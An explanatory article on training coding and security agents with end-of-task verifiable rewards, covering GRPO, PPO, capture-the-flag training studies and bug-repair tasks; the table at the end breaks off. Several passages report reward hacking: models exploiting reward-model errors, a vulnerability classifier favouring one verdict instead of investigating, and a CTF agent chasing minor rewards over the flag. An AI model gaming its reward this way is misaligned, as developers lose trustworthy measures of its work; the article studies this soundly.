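# Training coding and security agents with a reward only at the end: how far it works over long tasks

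## What is a terminal verifiable reward, and how does a model learn from it?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. For language models, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that decides whether work is correct, such as a test suite for software or a comparison with a known answer. A verifiable reward is terminal when it arrives only once, after the model has finished. Developers use such rewards to train agents, which are language models that work through a series of commands, to repair software and solve security exercises. These tasks can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and the model receives a single reward for all of them.

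### The training loop

Suppose a Python library has a function that adds one year to a date, and the function crashes on 29 February. The agent receives a written description of the fault and a copy of the library in an isolated environment. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search for the function's name, and the environment runs the command and returns the output. The agent may spend further turns opening files, reproducing the crash, editing the code and running it again, until it issues a command to submit the repair. Then a test suite that the agent had no access to runs on the changed library. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

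A complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, its record is the trajectory, and the number of turns is the horizon. In training, the model produces many rollouts of many tasks, the verifier scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The updated model then produces the next batch of rollouts. This loop requires tasks and a way to check the attempts, but no worked solutions for the model to imitate. Many developers still begin with a warm start, a round of supervised training on successful trajectories, so that the agent at least issues well-formed commands.

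Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, built a loop of this kind around real bug reports from GitHub. They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment's full state consists of files and running processes, but the agent receives only the output of its commands, so it must base each decision on the history of everything written and returned so far. The model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Given the history, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward at every turn before the last is zero, so the total reward of a trajectory depends only on the test results. Because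 unreliable tests would make that reward unreliable, Golubev and colleagues ran them 50 times to remove tasks with inconsistent results.

### From single answers to agents

The method was first applied at scale to problems with a single answer.<br>

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Earlier training had relied on a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Tulu 3 replaced it with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and used it on mathematics problems and on instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the 70-billion version did not improve on that test.

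The Chinese company DeepSeek obtained a much larger effect. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the verifier compared final mathematical answers with the reference and ran competition programs against test cases. One model, trained this way with no supervised stage first, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit their errors during large-scale training.

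A model that solves a mathematics problem in one pass gets no new information between reading the question and having its answer graded. Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate case of the general problem, in which every action changes the environment and returns new information. Work on the general problem grew quickly in 2025. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the change as a move from models that generate a single output to policies that make a sequence of decisions. The reward hardly changed, since a test suite run after eighty turns returns the same kind of number as an answer key checked after one.

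### How a reward changes the model

Most of this training uses a policy gradient. The idea is to let the model act, see how well it did, and then shift the weights so that the tokens it wrote become more probable after a good result and less probable after a bad one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

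Here $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is everything that came before it, and the gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. Its magnitude sets the size of the step, and its sign determines whether the step makes the token more or less probable. The formula differentiates only the model's own probabilities, so a test suite can supply the reward even though it isn't differentiable.

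Multiplying by the raw reward would also work in principle, but the gradient estimate would be very noisy. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. The noise is worst where rewards are only 0 or 1. Training therefore needs a way to estimate the baseline, which is the result to expect on a given task.

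Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the expectation from other attempts at the same task. The model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

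Every token the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives this same value, from the first search command to the final submission. Text from the environment, such as file listings, error messages and test logs, receives none, because rewarding the model for it would train the model to predict tool output. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore mask this text so that only action tokens count in the update. Search-R1, a system trained to use a search engine, also masks retrieved passages, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes this masking as a way to keep training stable.

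In a group of eight attempts at the date bug where two pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight values sum to zero. The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for group estimates in general. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation would give +1.62 and -0.54.

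The same calculation for other numbers of successes shows how the method distributes its effort.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 | +0.88 / -0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 | +0.75 / -0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 | +0.50 / -0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 | +0.13 / -0.88 |
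| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A rare success on a hard task leads to a large update, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. Lambert treats this bias as a trade-off. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so nearly uniform groups no longer count for more than their spread of rewards warrants. But it also gives less weight to a hard task with one success in the group, which may be the case the model can learn most from.

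When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, but the advantages remain zero. Golubev and colleagues, who use groups of ten, drop such samples before the update. Their reward also includes a penalty that grows linearly once a rollout passes a set number of turns and reaches 1 at the turn limit. Rewards can therefore still differ within a group of ten successes, but the differences reflect the number of turns rather than correctness.

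Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older alternative, gets the expected reward from a critic, a second network that reads the trajectory up to a given token and predicts the final reward. If the critic expects 0.3 before the agent opens the right file and 0.6 afterwards, later tokens are measured against a higher baseline than earlier ones, so PPO can give different advantages to different parts of one rollout. However, PPO requires training this second network, which is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is hard to make a critic accurate at every token when only the last one carries a reward. Evidence on which method suits agents better is mixed. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small models in four simple environments. PPO trained for longer than GRPO before collapsing in a gambling task and a box-pushing puzzle, while GRPO was more stable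 in a game with random movement, where the value of a position is hard to predict.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward at the end need not be all or nothing. If the verifier runs $n$ tests and the repair passes $k$ of them, the two usual choices are

$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = n \\ 0 & \text{if } k < n \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{dense}} = \frac{k}{n}$$

A repair that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0 under the sparse rule and 0.9 under the dense one. Dense rewards can differ between failures, so a group with no complete success may still produce non-zero advantages. Some researchers, including Wang and Ammanabrolu, use "dense" for rewards that arrive at intermediate turns. The formula above instead gives partial credit at the end, without identifying which turns earned it.

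### Keeping the updates under control

The model generates its own training data, so a bad update also damages the data for the next update. Developers have several ways to limit this damage.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the rollout. Schulman and colleagues maximise

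$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

with $\varepsilon$ around 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. With a positive advantage, the update can push this up, but beyond 0.12 the token contributes no further gradient. With a negative advantage the push stops below 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the correction goes through in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and removing all limits gave -0.39. The best setting for language models is less clear. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which permits an elevenfold increase, and warned that low values cut off the gradient for many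 tokens while high ones risk instability.

A KL penalty limits the total distance travelled over many updates. It subtracts $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)}$$

and the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. The result is zero when the trained model and a fixed reference model agree, and grows as they diverge. Researchers on the *Tulu 3* project found that weakening the penalty let the model drift further and that its average score across other tests typically fell. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where it also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. According to Lambert, many developers who train on verifiable rewards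 now switch the penalty off entirely.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are at a given point:

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06. Some decline during training is normal, since a model should become more certain as it learns a task. But a policy with almost no entropy will produce nearly identical rollouts. Schulman and colleagues describe an optional entropy bonus in the objective, which rewards the model for spreading probability across more tokens.

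The policy-gradient formula also assumes that the model being updated is the one that produced the rollouts, which is called on-policy training. This is inefficient for agents, because one rollout with many slow commands can leave the rest of the hardware idle until it finishes. Many systems therefore generate rollouts and train at the same time, so the learner receives data from a slightly older version of the model. The Tulu project always trained on the second most recent batch, partly to make runs reproducible. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for some of the mismatch, but large ratios make the estimate erratic, so developers often cap them. Lambert explains that even identical weights do not guarantee on-policy data, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities. These differences add up over thousands of tokens.

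How the loss is averaged matters more as rollouts get longer. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the group, so a token in a hundred-turn rollout counts for less than one in a ten-turn rollout with the same advantage. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Golubev and colleagues use, averages over all tokens in the batch, so each token has equal weight and long rollouts have more influence in total.

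### What a long horizon adds

Agents need room to investigate and correct mistakes, so cutting their tasks short can keep them from learning. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model with 8 billion parameters on software tasks, a limit of 10 tool calls left its score at 3%, no better than before training. With 40 calls and a larger text allowance, it reached 22%. But the extra steps create three difficulties when the reward comes only at the end.

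The first problem is diluted credit. In a successful rollout of a hundred turns, the edit that fixed the bug and a pointless directory listing receive the same advantage. In a failed rollout, the update also discourages any turns that correctly located the fault.

A longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong, so it is more common for every attempt in a group to fail and provide no learning signal. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will almost always contain only failures. The update from that group is then zero, however much computing time the attempts used.

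The third difficulty is that the agent explores less as it trains. Training makes it more likely to repeat what has already worked, so it has less chance of finding another approach. In one of the simple games that Wang and colleagues studied, the variation in reward dropped sharply at training step 40, while performance was still close to its best. The average reward collapsed at step 90.

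## How do security challenges supply the reward, and what has training on them shown?

Capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, are security puzzles in which the solver must find a secret string, called the flag, by breaking a weak cipher, exploiting a faulty website or working out what a compiled program does. Teachers have long used CTFs to train people, and researchers now use them to test and train agents. Nobody should be able to get the flag without solving the challenge, so a correct flag is strong evidence that the solver succeeded.

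### The flag as a verifier

The verifier only has to compare the submitted string with the correct flag, which takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same verdict. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how agents react to deceptive material in CTFs, notes that the same challenge and check can be used with many agents under identical conditions. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of handling the flag. Some challenges store only a hash, a fingerprint that does not reveal the original string. Others generate a new flag when the environment starts, so an agent can't pass by remembering an old one.

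A flag is also nearly impossible to guess, since 16 random hexadecimal characters have $16^{16}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible values. Security tasks with a yes-or-no answer lack this protection. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to decide whether functions from real software were vulnerable, then tested it on pairs containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Rewarding only the verdict left the model free to favour one answer instead of investigating, and it called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs and classified both correctly in 27.7%. When the reward also depended on citing the right evidence and naming the right class of weakness, the first figure fell to 19.0% and the second rose to 37.8%.

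A flag is therefore a good test of whether the agent finished, but it doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. An agent that finds the weakness and writes most of a working solution, but makes a mistake in the last step, earns the same 0 as one that only listed files. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges. The model solved 47.8% of the challenges' subtasks, but only 5.0% of the whole challenges without guidance. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on checkpoints within ten challenges, and the best model completed 35% on average. A flag-only reward would give no credit for the checkpoints reached in unfinished runs.

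The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent reached the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) notes that a successful trajectory can become training data without anyone examining the path, which the designer may never have intended.

### Copying successful attempts

The simplest way to train with a flag is to use it as a filter. Zhuo and colleagues collected 658 challenges from competitions held between 2011 and 2025, using an archive maintained by pwn.college, a security-teaching platform from Arizona State University. An automated pipeline built an isolated environment for each challenge, and 650 of them passed the checks in all three trials of the pipeline.

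Two large models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges with a limit of 40 turns. They produced 1,006 successful trajectories, covering 274 of the 658 challenges. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two successes per challenge and dropped those that exceeded the training length, which left 486 trajectories. They fine-tuned three smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them.

The larger models succeeded more often when they were shown public write-ups of a challenge with the flags removed. Across six models, this raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. The write-ups were then deleted from the recorded trajectories. Varying details such as port numbers and file paths between attempts also helped the larger models. With four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges in varied environments and 169 in fixed ones.

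The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, improved its average single-attempt score from 22.0% to 31.9% across three benchmarks that differ greatly in difficulty. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a gain of 11.6 points for the same project, which appears in another version of the abstract, but the detailed results support a gain of 9.9 points.

| Benchmark | Level | Challenges | Before | After |
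|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

In numbers of challenges, the gains are roughly 16, 11 and 5, so about half of the total improvement came from the high-school set.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) used simulated trajectories instead of working environments, so no running challenge could confirm that the recorded commands worked. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 9,464 of these trajectories reached 33.4% on the same three benchmarks. CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of that score with about a twentieth of the data. This suggests that each verified trajectory is more valuable than an unverified one, although the two data sets also differ in other ways.

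Neither project used reinforcement learning. Zhuo and colleagues call their method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and they name reinforcement learning as a next step. The two methods change the weights in different directions:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{imitation}} \propto \sum_{i:\,R_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{RL}} \propto \sum_{i} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

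Here $\tau_i$ stands for the agent's own tokens in trajectory $i$. Filtered imitation trains only on successful trajectories, whereas GRPO also makes the behaviour in failed ones less likely.

It also matters which model makes the attempts. In CTF-Dojo, larger models made the attempts once and the students copied them. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts, so it can learn from mistakes that a stronger model would not make. But a student that never succeeds has no successes to learn from, whereas one trained by imitation can still learn from its teacher's.

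### Reinforcement learning over four to eight turns

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) solved the shortage of tasks by generating them. Their program creates puzzles based on 50 types of cryptographic weakness, with random keys and flags. It supplied 5,000 training challenges and 50 test challenges, which they validated by hand. The agent was the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, which could run Python code at most four times per challenge. They trained it with GRPO for 250 steps, each using four challenges with eight rollouts per challenge.

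Muzsai and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1.0 for finding the flag. It could also earn 0.1 for an answer in the right format, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.5 for code that ran without an error. It lost reward if it invented the output of its code or gave a made-up flag before doing any work. A complete success could earn 1.8, and an attempt that never found the flag could still earn up to 0.8.

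In early experiments with harder challenges, the model collected these smaller rewards and stopped pursuing the flag. This can happen because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives a minor reward as much influence as the main one when nothing else varies within the group. Suppose that all eight rollouts miss the flag, and the only difference is that four run their code without an error, which earns them 0.5 more. The standard deviation is then 0.25 and the advantages are +1 and -1, the same as if four rollouts had captured the flag and four had failed. Muzsai and colleagues responded to the problem by training only on easy challenges.

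The minor skills also improved first. The share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps. The flag capture rate rose more gradually, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. At these rates, captured flags accounted for about a fifth of the average reward at the start and about a third at the end, before deductions.

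After training without hints, the agent solved 88% of the test challenges at least once in eight attempts, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives a starting score of 35%, while the results table implies 10%, which is the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges. However, Muzsai and colleagues describe the scores after training as results on the easy subset. If 35% is the untrained score on that subset, the comparable gain is 53 points instead of 78. The trained agent solved only 24% of the challenges in at least five of eight attempts.

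The training transferred little to picoCTF, a public set of 120 challenges from several fields. The agent trained without hints gained one percentage point, and the versions given hints for some or all of their training gained eleven. Most of these challenges include files that the agent could not process well, so they are a hard test of what it had learned.

Kong and colleagues allowed eight turns. They started from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it in two stages for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The first stage used more than 500 expert walkthroughs, divided into about 14,000 steps. The model earned reward when its next command matched the expert's. Kong and colleagues call this offline reinforcement learning, but the commands were never run, so the reward did not depend on whether they worked.

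The second stage was reinforcement learning in a live environment, using GRPO with four rollouts for each InterCode-CTF challenge. The agent earned 1.0 for capturing the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for each malformed or failed command and 0.2 for ending with a wrong flag. GRPO used the sum of these rewards over the whole rollout.

This reward would be hard to extend to longer tasks. Eight harmless commands that make no progress towards the flag earn 0.8, less than the 1.0 for capturing it, but a hundred would earn 10. Even within eight turns, an agent that runs seven valid commands before capturing the flag earns 1.7, while one that captures it immediately earns 1.0.

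With three attempts per task, the trained model solved six Cybench challenges (15.0%), up from three (7.5%). On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, it solved eight, up from one. With only the first stage of training, the model solved five challenges on Cybench and three on AutoPenBench, and with only the second stage it solved four and three. Combining the stages clearly worked best on AutoPenBench, but on Cybench it added only one solved challenge over the first stage alone.

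### Reinforcement learning over twenty rounds

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of an end-of-task reward in security. The agent starts with an ordinary account on a misconfigured Linux system and has to obtain root access (full administrative control). It succeeds if it gains access to a random secret on the system that only the root user can read, so the verifier works much like a flag.

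Normann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 successful trajectories from a larger model. They then trained it with a method similar to GRPO, using eight rollouts per environment and a limit of 20 rounds. A round is one model response and all its tool calls, so it can contain several commands. A program generated the training environments without the passwords, file names or other specifics of the 12 test scenarios.

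The untrained model succeeded in 49 of 120 test runs, or 40.8%. Imitation raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. Imitation produced the larger gain, but reinforcement learning eliminated about two thirds of the remaining failures.

Normann and colleagues compared four versions of the reward on separate generated environments to find out which worked best. The basic version gave +1 for root access and -1 for failure. For successful rollouts only, the others added a bonus for using few rounds, a small bonus for low running time, or both. All versions deducted 0.05 if the agent made an invalid tool call, but every success still earned more than any failure.

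| Reward | Best version: success within 5 rounds | Best version: success within 20 rounds | After 1,000 steps: success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and few rounds | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome and low running time | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Outcome and both bonuses | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The model started at 76% after imitation training, so rewarding only the outcome produced 12 of the 14 points that the best versions gained. Each figure comes from 100 runs and has a margin of error of roughly six points near 90%, so the differences between 87% and 90% are probably noise.

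The effects on speed and on later training are larger. The bonus for finishing in few rounds made the agent much faster at first, but its success rate later fell to 75%. Agents trained with it often tried familiar methods before seeing any evidence that those methods would work. Performance on unseen environments fell under all four rewards while success in training stayed high, which points to overfitting.

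Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate progress but had no reliable way to measure it across different types of weakness. Their results suggest that they did not need such rewards for tasks of this length. The tasks were also shorter than the 20-round limit implies, since 94 of the 112 successful test runs needed no more than five rounds. The remaining failures all occurred in the one scenario whose type of weakness was deliberately left out of training, and extending the limit to 60 rounds helped little. The agent succeeded in that scenario in two of ten attempts within 20 rounds and three within 60. After imitation alone, it had not succeeded in any within 20.

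Both of the 2025 studies used a flag in training, and Kong and colleagues did so in a live environment. Normann and colleagues nevertheless write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously applied verifiable rewards to an interactive security task.

### Rewarding the reproduction of real bugs

CTFs are artificial, as *AgentLSD* acknowledges, because their designers build them as puzzles rather than taking them from software in use. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi used real vulnerabilities to train its MiMo models. The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The agent receives a project's source code, a compiled program and a description of one known bug, and must construct an input that triggers that bug.

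A crash is easy to detect, but a complex program may have dozens of bugs that an input can reach. The verifier must therefore establish that the agent triggered the right one. Xiaomi relies on sanitizers, which are tools that detect memory errors and similar faults while a program runs and report what went wrong. The reward for an input $x$ requires a match with the original bug report on two points:

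$$R(x) = \mathbf{1}[\text{type}(x) = \text{type}^*] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{location}(x) = \text{location}^*]$$

The type is the kind of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The location is the first entry from the project's own code in the list of function calls active at the crash. If the target is an overflow in a function that reads image headers, the agent earns nothing for an overflow in the function that decodes colours, or for a different kind of error in the header function.

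CyberGym, an earlier benchmark for the same kind of task, uses two versions of the program. It accepts an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. This sounds reasonable, but Xiaomi found that it gives false verdicts in two situations:

- If the repair is incomplete, a correct input may still crash the repaired version, and the check rejects it.
- If the repaired version also contains unrelated changes, these can alter whether an input crashes it. The verdict then depends on something other than the target bug.

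Xiaomi also rejected language models as judges because they gave different verdicts on the same input in different runs. If a judge accepts the wrong crash during training, the whole sequence of misguided actions that led to it becomes more likely.

Some of CyberGym's task descriptions were also wrong or too vague to identify a single bug, so an agent could follow the description and still fail. Xiaomi takes the description and the expected answer from the same sanitizer report. Matching text is consistent and takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish two bugs of the same type in the same function.

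Security made up 4% of the tasks in Xiaomi's main reinforcement-learning run. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, so there were about 1,000 security rollouts per step. The largest model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 94.0% on a corrected version of CyberGym, compared with 40.0% for its predecessor. The increase can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because Xiaomi also changed the training before reinforcement learning and added a distillation stage after it, in which the model learned from several specialised teacher models.

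An experiment with a smaller model isolates the effect better. Xiaomi fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on data from MiMo, which raised its score on an internal test of bug reproduction from 5.7% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 bug-reproduction tasks then raised it to 47.0%. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, so this shows improvement at the rewarded skill rather than at security work in general.

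For the larger models, bug reproduction scores were a poor predictor of performance on harder security work. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of the two main models, scored 95.1% on CyberGym, which tests bug reproduction, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym, which requires a working attack. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored slightly lower on CyberGym but reached 17.8% on ExploitGym.

### The evidence for a hundred turns

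No public study appears to have trained an agent on CTFs of about a hundred turns with the flag as the only reward. The studies that state a turn limit set it far lower, and the one with the highest limit used imitation learning.

| Work | How the verifier's result entered training | Limit per attempt | Most a failed attempt could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Filter for imitation | 40 turns | No reward used |
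| Muzsai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 4 tool calls | 0.8 |
| Kong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 8 turns | 0.8 |
| Normann and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after imitation | 20 rounds | -1 |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, security tasks | Reinforcement learning in a mixed run | Not stated | 0 |

MiMo-V2.6 may have trained on much longer security tasks. Its rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens across all subjects, which would be about 70 to 150 turns at 1,000 to 1,500 tokens per turn, including tool output. But most of the tasks involved coding, and Xiaomi gives no separate figure for security. Even if the security rollouts were that long, the run would not isolate the effect of an outcome-only reward, because the general training method also penalized long solutions and faulty tool calls.

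Research on simulated computer networks suggests that training with a reward only at the end may be difficult. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) explains that meaningful results, such as control of a machine, come only after many preparatory actions, which slows learning and makes it hard to tell which actions contributed to the result. It also describes reinforcement learning as much less explored for attacking agents than for defending ones.

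A shortage of suitable tasks helps explain the gap. Zhuo and colleagues compared CTF-Dojo with eleven earlier security environments and found that none of the eleven provided training tasks. Generated challenges are plentiful, but the ones Muzsai and colleagues used for training could be solved in four tool calls. Difficult competition challenges would require longer attempts, and even the large models in CTF-Dojo solved less than half of the collection within 40 turns.

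Outcome-only rewards have given encouraging results at the task lengths researchers have tested. In Normann and colleagues' comparison, a success-or-failure reward with a small penalty for invalid calls raised performance from 76% to 88%. But the model already solved most of its tasks before reinforcement learning began, and most of its later successes on the final test took five rounds or fewer. An agent facing a hundred-turn CTF would have neither a high starting success rate nor such short tasks.

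## How do coding tasks supply the reward, and what has training on them shown?

Software repair has far more training tasks than security does. Public repositories contain many thousands of bugs that developers have already described, fixed and tested, and each can become a task. Coding agents also make much longer attempts than the agents in the security studies, and some now average close to a hundred steps per task.

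### From a bug report to a training task

A typical bug fix on GitHub comes with an issue (a written report of the fault), a patch that repairs it, and tests that confirm the repair. To build a task, a program restores the repository to its state just before the patch and installs everything the code needs in an isolated container. The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the patch or the new tests.

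After the agent submits its repair, the verifier runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the original patch, so they check the repair itself. Pass-to-pass tests pass both with and without that patch, so they check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent usually earns the reward only if every test in both groups passes.

For the function that crashes on 29 February, a fail-to-pass test might add a year to 29 February 2024 and check that the result is 28 February 2025. If the issue doesn't specify which date is correct, an agent that reasonably chooses 1 March gets no reward. Such hidden requirements make the reward unreliable, because the agent had no way of knowing which date the test required.

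Much of the work is therefore rejecting bad tasks. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They removed tasks whose tests required the agent to guess function or module names, and tasks that a language model had rated as unclear or badly tested. They also required that the original patch change at most seven files and fewer than 500 lines.

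*MiMo-V2.6* describes a more elaborate process. When a patch has no adequate issue, a language model writes one from the patch and the surrounding code, with instructions not to reveal the solution. Xiaomi repeats the tests eight times to find unstable results. A coding agent then attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent judges every attempt against the task description. The tests may be incomplete if they pass a solution that the auditor judges wrong, or too strict if they fail one that it judges right. A flag in a security task needs no such audit because it has only one correct value, whereas a bug can have many acceptable fixes.

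Terminal tasks extend this approach to work that doesn't end in a patch. The agent gets a command line on a Linux machine, and the verifier inspects the machine's state when the agent finishes. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on 15,000 such tasks. About 18% involved scripting and automation, 17% software development and 14% system administration. A task might require the agent to search hundreds of commits for the change that introduced a defect, fix the defect and prove that the fix works. An attempt can take more than 300 tool calls.

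These terminal tasks are synthetic. A program takes an existing task, adds steps to its reference solution, and then changes the environment, verifier and instructions to match. The added steps make the work itself longer, not just the instructions. The program keeps the new task only if the reference solution passes the verifier in a fresh container. The verifiers report each check separately, which allowed Yang and colleagues to give partial credit.

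### An early demonstration

In August 2025, Golubev and colleagues showed that a reward from hidden tests could train an agent over dozens of turns. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters. It solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real Python issues, and its main weakness was frequent formatting errors in its commands.

The warm start dealt with this weakness. The model attempted each training task ten times, and Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, without examples from a stronger model. They left out turns that had caused formatting errors.

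Reinforcement learning followed in two stages. In the first, the context (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) was limited to 65,000 tokens, and each iteration used 300 problems with ten rollouts each. The second stage expanded the context to 131,000 tokens, doubled the maximum number of turns and used 100 problems per iteration. It also left out problems that the agent had never solved and those on which its success rate had reached two thirds.

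The algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate lower and upper limits for clipping:

$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\; 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\; 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} > \varepsilon_{\text{low}}$$

With an upper limit of 0.3 instead of 0.2, for example, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise to 0.13 instead of 0.12 before the gradient stops. The higher limit lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further, which helps prevent entropy collapse. Golubev and colleagues lowered the upper limit in the second stage to keep training stable.

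| Version | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, at least one success in ten | New issues from May, one attempt | New issues from June, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
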